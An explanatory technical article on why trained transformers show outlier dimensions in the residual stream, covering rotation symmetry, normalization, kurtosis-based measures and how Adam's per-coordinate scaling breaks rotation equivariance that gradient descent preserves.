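# Adaptive optimizers as the source of a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream

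## The residual stream, its coordinates and the optimizers that train it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and then adds to it. In trained models, a few entries in the list have values many times larger than the others. These are the same entries for nearly any input, although the basic design doesn't distinguish between entries. One proposed explanation is the algorithm that trains the network. Adam, the usual choice, sets a separate step size for every number it adjusts.

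### A running sum

The stream at a position starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so that x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀), then x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁), and so on. After any layer, the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

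A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads, and a head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three weight matrices (grids of learned numbers) to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot products of a position's query with its own key and the keys of earlier positions give a list of scores. The softmax function turns scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix maps the average back into the stream.

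An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. One matrix maps the stream vector to a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary item, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

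If we set normalization aside for now, every read from the residual stream and every write to it passes through a matrix. The nonlinear functions act on attention scores and on the MLP's inner vector, not on the entries of the stream.

### Coordinates are a choice of axes

A computer stores the residual stream as a list of coordinates, measured along a set of axes called a basis. An arrow in the plane with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5. If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the arrow, the same arrow has coordinates (5, 0).

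A transformer permits the same freedom. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. We can replace every stream vector x by Rx, every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ, and every matrix U that writes to it by RU. A layer that used to compute Wx now computes WRᵀRx, which equals Wx. The rotated model makes the same predictions with different numbers in its stream, and infinitely many rotations are possible.

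Unlike in the residual stream, the choice of axes in an MLP's hidden layer affects what the network computes, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changes the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the axes are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same vector has coordinates of about (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

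### Normalization

Most transformers rescale a copy of the stream before each layer reads it, which keeps activations and gradients at a manageable size. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while newer models such as Llama use the simpler RMSNorm, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) recounts. For a vector with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formulas are:

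- LayerNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ
- RMSNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The gains gᵢ are learned scales that start at 1, and the bᵢ are learned offsets. With gains at 1 and offsets at 0, LayerNorm turns (3, 1, −1, 1) into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean contributes little. RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's performance across several tasks and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent.

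Both formulas depend on the stored coordinates, because each coordinate has its own gain and LayerNorm's mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Elhage and colleagues handled this algebraically in 2021. The gains and the subtraction of the mean are fixed linear operations after training, so an analyst can multiply them into the next weight matrix, which leaves only division by one number for the whole vector. RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates does not depend on the stored axes, because rotation preserves length.

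### Training by gradient steps

Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, which for language models is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The gradient g of a weight θ is the rate at which the loss changes as θ changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient on a small batch of text and subtracts η times that estimate from each weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The other common optimizers modify this step with running averages.

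| Optimizer | Running averages | Step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | θ ← θ − η g |
| SGD with momentum | m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g | θ ← θ − η m |
| RMSProp | v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g² | θ ← θ − η g / (√v + ε) |
| Adam | m and v, both as above | θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) |

Here m is an average of recent gradients, and v, the second moment, is an average of their squares. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how many past steps count, roughly the last 10 at 0.9 and the last 1,000 at 0.999. Epsilon (ε) is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. In the table, momentum is a running average, as in *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017). Ruder's *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) omits the factor 1 − β₁, which gives the same updates with a different learning rate.

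Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky introduced RMSProp in their lecture slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*. They start from an older method that uses only the sign of each gradient, which works well when gradients differ greatly in size across weights but fails on small batches. For example, suppose a weight has a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The average is zero, so the weight should stay roughly where it is, but a sign-based rule moves it nine steps one way and one step back. RMSProp instead divides each gradient by the square root of v, a slowly changing average of the squared gradient. If v stays near its mean of 0.09, the denominator is 0.3, and nine moves of 0.33 cancel one of 3. The slides also note that separate learning rates deal only with effects aligned with the axes, whereas momentum does not depend on how the axes lie.

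Kingma and Ba (2014) combined the two averages in *Adam* and added a correction. Since m and v start at zero, they are too small early on. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that, for a constant gradient and β₂ = 0.999, the uncorrected v takes on the order of a thousand steps to settle. Adam therefore uses m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. Kingma and Ba recommend defaults of η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

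Suppose a weight has gradient 0.02 at the first step. Then m = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and v = 0.001 × 0.0004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷. The corrections give m̂ = 0.02 and v̂ = 0.0004. The ratio m̂/√v̂ is 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate, 0.001. A second weight with a gradient a hundred times smaller, 0.0002, also moves by 0.001, because the size of the gradient cancels in the ratio. Plain SGD at the same learning rate would move the first weight by 0.00002 and the second by 0.0000002.

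If the first weight's next gradient is −0.01, the two gradients partly cancel in m but not in v. Now m̂ is about 0.0042 and √v̂ about 0.0158, so the step shrinks to 0.00027. Adam therefore takes larger steps when a weight's gradients keep the same sign over time than when they change sign. Kingma and Ba show that the learning rate approximately bounds the step size. Epsilon matters only for tiny gradients. A weight whose gradient is 10⁻⁸ at the first step moves half as far as the others, and one with a smaller gradient moves even less.

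Adam does all of this separately for each weight, so each entry of each matrix has its own v. The entries themselves depend on the axes in which the computer stores the matrix. Adam remains one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

### The puzzle

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues concluded from this freedom to rotate that the residual stream has no privileged basis. They called a basis privileged when some part of the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with its axes, as a function like ReLU does inside an MLP layer. They also argued that it makes little sense to treat single entries of the stream as neurons, since any other set of axes would serve as well. Other senses of "privileged basis", and ways to measure them, came later.

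The following year, in *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found entries that clearly did stand out. They wanted to save memory by storing numbers in 8 bits, as integers from −127 to 127. The simplest method scales a whole table of values so that the largest magnitude becomes 127. If the largest is 60, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.42 and rounds to zero, so a single extreme entry can erase the information in many ordinary ones. This began to happen in larger models, and they traced it to coordinates with magnitudes up to 20 times larger than in the others.

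The researchers counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these extreme values, all in 6 coordinates. Nearly every outlier coordinate kept the same sign. The researchers checked ten models trained in three software frameworks, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

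The model depends on these coordinates. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, whereas zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1 percent.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) produced outlier dimensions in transformers of about 130 million parameters in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. Model size had at first seemed decisive, because the share of affected layers jumped from 65 to 100 percent between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. However, the same growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity.

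Large values alone would not contradict the 2021 argument, since a model may well need one very strong signal, but it is odd for that signal to be concentrated in one coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if a model picks its directions without regard to the stored axes, a large feature should spread over many coordinates and contribute roughly 1/√d of its magnitude to each. For d = 4,096, that is one sixty-fourth. Some shares will be larger by chance, but the largest of 4,096 random shares is typically only about four times the usual size. A factor of 20, in the same coordinate for token after token, needs a cause that distinguishes one stored axis from another.

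### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The literature uses similar names for two different phenomena. An outlier dimension, as Dettmers and colleagues described it, is a coordinate with large values across most tokens and inputs. A massive activation is a single extreme value at one of a few special tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) and gave a working definition of them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the stream at that layer. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same thresholds.

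In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest value in one middle layer was 2,622 against a median of 0.2, a ratio of about 13,000, compared with Dettmers's factor of 20. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in that layer qualified as massive. They were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, massive values appeared only at the first token. These values also behave like constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average over many texts, LLaMA2-7B predicted text as well as before, but setting them to zero destroyed its ability to do so.

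Sun and colleagues then looked for outlier dimensions in the same two models, using criteria adapted from Dettmers and colleagues. They found 10 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none coincided with a coordinate that held massive activations. This is good evidence that outlier dimensions and massive activations should be treated separately, though it covers only two closely related models. Massive activations also occupy a few fixed coordinates, so they raise the same question about axes, but an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

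In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed outlier dimensions to the optimizer. On this account, their large values lie along single coordinates because Adam and similar optimizers set a separate step size for each parameter, in the basis in which the computer stores the weights.

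## What "privileged basis" means and how it is measured

Papers on transformers use "privileged basis" for three properties. The first is that the architecture treats the coordinates differently from other directions, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The second is that a trained model's activations have different statistics along the coordinates than along other directions. The third is that single coordinates have meaning, so the value of one coordinate indicates something specific about the input.

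### Architecture, statistics and meaning

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the architectural sense. Elhage and colleagues had also used it in 2021, and by that test found a privileged basis in a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations, but not in its queries, keys and values.

Newer papers often use "privileged basis" in the statistical sense. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a privileged basis induced by training, in which some coordinate axes have statistics that differ systematically from the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses both senses in one passage, stating that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because the weights can absorb any rotation, but that one emerges in practice.

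An architecture can distinguish axes without any trace of them in the activation statistics. In an MLP layer with random Gaussian weights, the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, but its inputs look equally Gaussian along every direction. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found the same in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Bird built activation functions whose special axes did not coincide with the stored coordinates, then swept a cone from axis to axis and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. The share rose and fell in step with the function's axes after training but not before, even though the function was already in place before training.

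Unusual statistics don't imply meaning either. A coordinate that holds the value 30 for every token of every text is extreme, but it carries no information about the text. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, suspect that real outlier dimensions are similarly uninformative, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. Bird is also cautious about inferring meaning from alignment in general. To show that single neurons stand for concepts, a researcher would have to sort the inputs by concept and check whether each group has its own neuron.

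Finally, a coordinate can be interpretable for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Word embeddings contain a direction that corresponds roughly to gender. If someone rotates a model so that this direction lies along coordinate 17, that coordinate becomes interpretable, although the model's design hasn't changed. Conversely, Elhage, Hume and colleagues show that features often fail to line up with the axes even where an activation function distinguishes those axes from other directions, because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

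Outlier dimensions are therefore direct evidence for the statistical sense only.

### The rotation argument in full

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that a transformer with RMSNorm and no gains computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream. Write N(x) = x / RMS(x) for the normalization. A layer then computes F(x) = U σ(W N(x)), where W reads from the stream, U writes to it, and σ stands for everything in between, whether an MLP's nonlinearity or the attention operation. As before, every write gains a rotation R and every read its inverse Rᵀ, so U becomes RU and W becomes WRᵀ. The proof then follows the stream through the normalization and the running sum:

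1. The embedding of each token changes from x₀ to Rx₀.
2. Rotation preserves length, so RMS(Rx) = RMS(x) and N(Rx) = R N(x).
3. The rotation cancels in the read, so σ receives W N(x), exactly the numbers it received before.
4. The layer writes R F(x), and the new stream is Rx + R F(x) = R(x + F(x)).

After step 4 the stream is again a rotated copy of the original, so steps 2 to 4 repeat for every layer. The unembedding also reads from the stream and cancels the last rotation, so the model assigns each token the same probability as the original model does. Offsets that a layer adds when it writes must rotate too, while offsets on the reading side stay the same.

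The function σ can be anything. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, point out that R need not commute with σ, because the rotation cancels before σ is applied and returns only afterwards. In an attention layer, the rotation leaves the queries, keys, values and attention weights unchanged at every position.

*ARO* (2026) stresses that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation, because every layer adds to the same running sum. Thrash and colleagues explain that a model with a different rotation in each layer needs an extra matrix on the path that carries the stream forward.

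Ashkboos and colleagues use this freedom to shrink models. They rotate the residual stream so that its axes follow the directions of largest variance, then delete the coordinates with the least variance. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B and kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks without examples in the prompt.

The theorem compares two finished sets of weights. It doesn't establish that training treats them alike, which depends on the optimizer.

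### How normalization limits the argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* makes the argument for word embeddings by applying an arbitrary invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. Normalization rules out most choices of M. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a layer reads it with weights (1, 2), which gives 11. Doubling the first coordinate and halving the first weight still gives 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 = 11. But the RMS of the stream rises from 3.54 to 5.10, so the value read after normalization drops from 3.11 to 2.16. No constant factor can correct this for every stream vector, because the same doubling raises the RMS by a factor of 1.44 for (3, 4) and 1.71 for (4, 3).

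*DOTResize* (2025), a method for narrowing language models, gets around the restriction by splitting an invertible matrix into an orthogonal factor, which can pass through RMSNorm, and a second factor, which is applied after the normalization. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives a second reason to restrict the argument to rotations. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and rotations leave this sum unchanged while other linear maps generally do not.

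Per-coordinate gains are another obstacle to rotation. For example, gains of 2 and 1 double the first of two coordinates and leave the second unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the same operation would have to mix the two coordinates, which separate gains cannot do. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models to make them easier to store in 4 bits, therefore first folds the gains into the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021. A weight matrix W becomes W diag(g), where g is the list of gains, and any rotation is then possible.

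If the gains stay in place, little freedom to rotate the coordinates remains. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that when no two coordinates have the same gain at every normalization, the only permitted rotations are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Sweeney found that five public models meet this condition. With LayerNorm, signs cannot be flipped separately, so the only permitted changes are reordering coordinates and flipping all signs together. Permitted changes altered the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, but flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered its scores by about 106.

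So the axes matter for the parameters as stored, but not for the function once the gains are folded into the weights. This distinction matters because training acts on the stored parameters. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* gives the general rule that weights can absorb a rotation unless some component cannot rotate with them, such as per-coordinate gains or an unembedding matrix frozen during training.

An arbitrary rotation would also move the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which LayerNorm singles out when it subtracts the mean. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the embedding and every write to the residual stream, using the matrix I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. The model then needs only RMSNorm, and the theorem applies. The all-ones direction is in any case an unlikely source of outlier dimensions, because subtracting the mean treats every coordinate the same way.

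### Four measures

To test whether the stored axes are special in a trained model, researchers need measures that change under rotation. Vector lengths and the angles between vectors don't work because they are the same in every rotated basis. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) makes this point about comparisons between vision networks, and suggests gradually rotating the representation as a control to see whether the measured effect shrinks.

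Let X_αj be the value of coordinate j at token α, for n tokens and d coordinates. Four measures are common in work on outliers:

- Threshold count: the number of coordinates j for which |X_αj| > 6 at one or more tokens
- Per-token kurtosis: κ_α = mean_j (X_αj − μ_α)⁴ / [mean_j (X_αj − μ_α)²]², where μ_α is the mean of the d values at token α
- Kurtosis of per-coordinate root-mean-square: mean_j s_j⁴ / (mean_j s_j²)², where s_j = √(mean_α X_αj²)
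- Max-median ratio: max_j |X_αj| / median_j |X_αj|, usually averaged over tokens

Elhage and colleagues began their 2023 study with the threshold count, which they took from Dettmers and colleagues. The count is easy to understand but depends on the scale of the stream. If every embedding and every write doubles in size, a model with RMSNorm computes the same function (apart from the effect of the tiny constant in its denominator), but every value in the stream doubles, so more of them exceed 6.

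They therefore proposed per-token kurtosis, which needs no threshold, and averaged it over many tokens. Their argument for the reference value of 3 assumes that the directions of a model's features are random relative to the axes. A random direction can be drawn by taking d independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance and rescaling them to length 1, because such a Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. Each entry of a feature's direction is then close to a Gaussian draw with variance 1/d. The stream at a token is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aₖ of its feature, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. The d entries at one token should thus resemble d draws from a single Gaussian with variance (Σ aₖ²)/d. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 whatever its variance. With 1,024 entries, the kurtosis at a single token will typically differ from 3 by about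 0.15 through chance alone.

He and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. They first compute the typical size s_j of each coordinate over all inputs, then compare coordinates. Their measure is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and approaches d if one coordinate dominates completely. They don't subtract a mean, and report that subtracting one makes no qualitative difference. They also use the max-median ratio, which is closer to the practical problem of storing numbers in few bits. This ratio has a minimum of 1 and no upper limit. The two measures were highly correlated in their experiments.

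### A worked example

Consider a stream with 1,024 coordinates, where one is fixed at 30 and the others are independent standard Gaussian draws at every token. Kaul and colleagues analyse a similar idealized vector, with one large entry and Gaussian noise.

The mean is close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the per-token kurtosis. The average square is (30² + 1,023) / 1,024 = 1.88. A standard Gaussian has an average fourth power of 3, so the average fourth power over the whole vector is (30⁴ + 3 × 1,023) / 1,024 = 794. The kurtosis is 794 / 1.88², or about 225.

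In He and colleagues' measure, s is 30 for the fixed coordinate and 1 for the others. The average of s⁴ is (30⁴ + 1,023) / 1,024 = 792, and the average of s² is again 1.88. The result is also about 225 because the term 30⁴ is much larger than the other terms in both calculations.

Applying the same random rotation at every token leaves the vector's length at about 43.9. The fixed part of 30 spreads over all coordinates, with a typical share of 30/√1,024 = 0.94 in each, and the noise remains Gaussian. The table gives the results, with a stream of pure Gaussian noise for comparison. The threshold count assumes 131,072 tokens, the size of the test batch Elhage and colleagues used in 2023.

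| Measure | As stored | After rotation | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical largest magnitude at a token | 30 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Coordinates that ever exceed 6 | usually 1 | about 110 | usually 0 |
| Per-token kurtosis | 225 | 3 | 3 |
| Kurtosis of per-coordinate root-mean-square | 225 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Max-median ratio | 44 | 5 | 5 |

Per-token kurtosis and the max-median ratio return to their values for pure noise. The measure from He and colleagues does not fully return, because the fixed part gives some coordinates a larger share at every token, and averaging over tokens preserves this difference. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the mean squares along the stream's principal directions, a random rotation of a wide stream gives about 1 + 2 Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)², which is 1.44 here. The result is close to 1 when many directions contribute equally and close to 3 when a single direction dominates. A value of 2 can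 therefore occur in a stream with no preferred axes.

The rotation removes the alignment but increases the number of coordinates that pass the threshold. Before the rotation, the value in the fixed coordinate exceeds 6 at every token. Afterwards, only about 1,600 values in the whole batch exceed 6, but they are spread over about 110 coordinates. Many coordinates passing the threshold at some point is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless the same few pass it repeatedly. This is why Dettmers and colleagues also required large values to appear in a minimum share of tokens and layers.

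Kurtosis also depends on the model's width, d. Kaul and colleagues calculate that it grows in proportion to d for their idealized vector, and they expect wider models to have higher values. Kurtosis grows this way only if the outlier's square exceeds d. The same outlier value of 30 in a stream with 8,192 coordinates gives a per-token kurtosis of about 83, less than half the kurtosis at 1,024 coordinates.

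### What a kurtosis of 3 leaves open

A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence that the stored axes are statistically special. But a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out features aligned with those axes, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. For example, a model could store 1,024 independent features, one per coordinate, with the strength of each following a standard Gaussian. Each coordinate would have its own meaning, but the kurtosis would be 3, the same as for random directions. No statistic of the activations could reveal the alignment, because their distribution would be the same after any rotation. Elhage and colleagues thought this case unlikely because they expected many features to be sparse, meaning absent at most tokens. Sparse features along single coordinates would push the kurtosis above 3.

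Alignment can also lower kurtosis. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, the activations sit at the corners of a cube whose faces are perpendicular to the stored axes, but the kurtosis is only 1. An average over tokens or layers could mix low and high values and be near the Gaussian value of 3. Recomputing the measure after a random rotation helps, but matching results show only that this measure found no difference.

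### Numbers from different papers

Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so an excess kurtosis of 222 is equivalent to a plain kurtosis of 225. The measure in He et al. has a different reference point, and a value of 1 does not mean lighter tails than a Gaussian. No formula converts it into per-token kurtosis, because the two measures average in a different order, which changes which kinds of outlier count.

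The two measures can give very different results, as two invented examples show. In the first, a stream of 1,024 coordinates over 2,048 tokens is standard Gaussian noise except for a single value of 1,000 at the first token, which is a massive activation and not an outlier dimension. The per-token kurtosis is about 1,022 at that token and 3 at the others, for an average of 3.5. He and colleagues' measure gives 108, because the square of that one value raises the mean square of its whole coordinate. In the second example, each token sets 10 of 1,000 coordinates to +10 or −10 and the rest to zero, and every coordinate is active equally often. The per-token kurtosis is about 100, but He and colleagues' measure is 1, because no coordinate is larger than any other over the whole text.

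The measures also depend on where in the model they are taken. RMSNorm without gains divides all values at a token by the same number, so it does not change per-token kurtosis or the max-median ratio. It can drastically change He and colleagues' measure, which pools tokens whose activations differ in size. In the example with a single value of 1,000, normalization shrinks that value to about 32, and the measure falls from 108 to 1.00. Per-coordinate gains can change all four measures. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires the same formula, the same point in the network and a similar width, or else the activations themselves, from which to recompute the measures.

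## Why gradient descent has no preferred coordinates and Adam does

A transformer without per-coordinate gains has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, one for each rotation of its residual stream. Suppose two training runs start from two of these sets and use the same batches of text in the same order. With gradient descent, the two models remain rotated copies of each other and keep making the same predictions, but with Adam they generally stop being equivalent at the first step.

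### Rotation equivariance

Let f(w) be the loss of a network whose parameters form the vector w, and let Q be a rotation of that vector. The function f_Q(w) = f(Qᵀw) is the same loss landscape rotated by Q. An optimizer is rotation equivariant if rotating the landscape and the starting point by Q rotates the whole training path by Q, so that the path w₀, w₁, w₂, … on f becomes Qw₀, Qw₁, Qw₂, … on f_Q. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*.

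Gradient descent satisfies it. By the chain rule, the gradient of f_Q at the point Qw is Q∇f(w). One step from Qw therefore gives

Qw − ηQ∇f(w) = Q(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the ordinary next point turned by Q. The same reasoning applies at every later step. It also covers SGD if both runs use the same batches, because each batch defines a loss function of its own.

Several common additions leave the proof intact:

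- Momentum replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients. Each of them carries the factor Q, so the sum does too.
- Weight decay multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below 1, and multiplying by a number commutes with rotation.
- Clipping by global norm shrinks the gradient to a maximum length if it is too long. Rotation preserves length, so both runs shrink their gradients by the same factor.

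Rotating the residual stream is a special case. The matching changes to the embeddings and weight matrices preserve the sum of squared parameters, so together they are a single rotation Q of the whole parameter vector. If the model has no per-coordinate gains, Q also leaves the loss unchanged, so f_Q and f are the same function. If two gradient descent runs start from parameters related by Q, their parameters therefore stay related by Q at every step.

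### Where the proof fails for Adam

Adam's average of past gradients, m, behaves like momentum, so the proof still holds for it. The proof fails for the second moment, v, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient separately. For example, if two parameters have gradient (3, 1), the squares are (9, 1). Rotating the gradient 45 degrees clockwise gives (2.83, −1.41), with squares (8, 2). But rotating (9, 1) by the same angle gives (7.07, −5.66), which can't be a list of squares because it contains a negative number.

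Because Adam divides element by element, this mismatch affects the step. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the learning rate, so only the sign of each gradient matters. In the stored axes, (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). In the rotated axes, (2.83, −1.41) becomes (1, −1), and rotating this back gives (1.41, 0). The table omits the learning rate and the minus sign, which both methods share.

| Optimizer | Step in the stored axes | Step in the rotated axes, rotated back |
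|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Both of Adam's steps lower the loss and have the same length, but they point 45 degrees apart. The directions differ only because the steps were computed in different coordinate axes.

Adam is still equivariant under changes that only reorder the parameters or flip their signs, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Squaring each gradient entry removes its sign, and reordering the entries before or after squaring gives the same result. So Adam treats all coordinate axes alike, but differently from diagonal directions.

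### From one step to a trained model

The symmetry argument against outlier dimensions extends this reasoning from single steps to complete training runs. It has three premises:

1. Loss: rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged.
2. Initialization: any set of random starting weights is exactly as likely as its rotated copies.
3. Update: the optimizer is equivariant under rotations of the stream.

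It follows that any set of trained weights is exactly as likely as its rotated copies. For a fixed data order, let T(θ₀) be the weights that training produces from initial weights θ₀. The loss and update premises give T(Qθ₀) = Q T(θ₀). By the initialization premise, Qθ₀ has the same distribution as θ₀, so T(Qθ₀), and therefore Q T(θ₀), has the same distribution as T(θ₀).

Under this conclusion, a trained model can still have a dominant direction, such as one with a huge constant value, but that direction would be equally likely to point anywhere. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the chance that a random unit vector has an entry of 0.5 or more in any coordinate is below 1 in 10²⁵⁰. If a trained model's dominant direction lies along a single coordinate, at least one premise must be false.

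### Testing the premises

Per-coordinate gains break the premise that rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged. The premise holds at the start of training, when all gains equal 1, but each gain receives its own gradient, and the premise fails once the gains differ. Even plain gradient descent could then treat coordinates differently, so isolating Adam's effect requires a model with no gains or a single shared one. Dropout on the residual stream also breaks the premise, because it sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training.

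Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm breaks less of the rotational symmetry, because rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed can still turn any coordinate axis to infinitely many other directions.

The initialization premise holds exactly if the weights are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance within each matrix, because their joint probability depends only on the sum of their squares. It fails for weights drawn uniformly from an interval, because these fill a cube, whose corners are farther from the centre than its faces. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in images with vision-language models, names uniform initialization and Adam as the main algorithmic reasons why two equivalent models can differ after training, but does not attribute the observed differences to either one alone.

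Uniform initialization should have little effect in a wide transformer. Each value that a layer adds to the stream is a sum over many weights, and such sums are nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of a single weight. Embeddings are an exception because their entries go into the stream directly. But a uniform distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8, below the Gaussian value of 3, so uniformly initialized embeddings give the stream lighter tails than a Gaussian at the start.

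Element-wise gradient clipping, another common choice, also violates the update premise. It limits each gradient entry to a fixed range, so a limit of 1 turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), as Adam's first step does. Clipping the same gradient to a global norm of 1 gives (0.95, 0.32), which still points along the gradient. An SGD run with element-wise clipping is therefore a poor control for an experiment about Adam.

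Finite precision makes every optimizer slightly dependent on the axes, because a computer rounds each stored number separately. Maes and colleagues tested whether this matters by training GPT-2 with SGD, once normally and once with all steps computed in randomly rotated axes. The two runs performed identically. A small difference appeared when they used FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that amplified the rounding errors, so they left it out of their other experiments. Rounding did not noticeably affect training speed, but the test does not rule out that it favours single coordinates.

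None of these violations distinguishes one coordinate from another. Shuffling the coordinates of the stream, along with the gains and uniformly drawn weights, only shuffles the results of Adam and element-wise clipping. The violations can explain why coordinates differ from other directions, but not why LLaMA2-7B has its massive activations in coordinate 1415 rather than 1416. That must depend on chance, through the starting weights and the order of the data. There is no reason to expect a second run with new random weights to use the same coordinate.

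### A broken symmetry does not predict outliers

If all the premises hold, no coordinate can be systematically singled out. If any premise fails, the argument doesn't show whether one will be. Adam's dependence on the axes makes outlier dimensions possible, but it doesn't imply that they will appear.

In the two-parameter example, Adam turned an uneven gradient, (3, 1), into an even step, (1, 1). From this step alone, one might expect Adam to make the residual stream's coordinates more similar. To attribute outliers to Adam, we therefore need a mechanism by which separate step sizes make a few coordinates grow over many steps.

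The argument also does not show which violation is responsible. Many standard transformers combine Adam with per-coordinate gains, and either could be enough to produce a privileged basis. Only experiments that change one factor at a time can separate their effects.

### Which optimizers are equivariant

Singh (August 2026) classifies optimizers by whether they are equivariant in models that contain a product of two matrices, UVᵀ. Rotating the inner axes that the matrices share, so that U becomes UQ and V becomes VQ, leaves the product unchanged. The matrices that write to the residual stream share axes in this way with those that read from it.

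| Optimizer | How it scales the gradient | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | one factor for all entries | yes |
| Scalar-Adam | one second moment shared by all parameters | yes |
| Muon | makes all nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix equal | yes |
| Shampoo | multiplies by matrices built from past gradients | yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | a separate second moment for each entry | no |
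| signSGD, Lion | the sign of each entry | no |
| Adafactor | row and column averages of squared entries | no |

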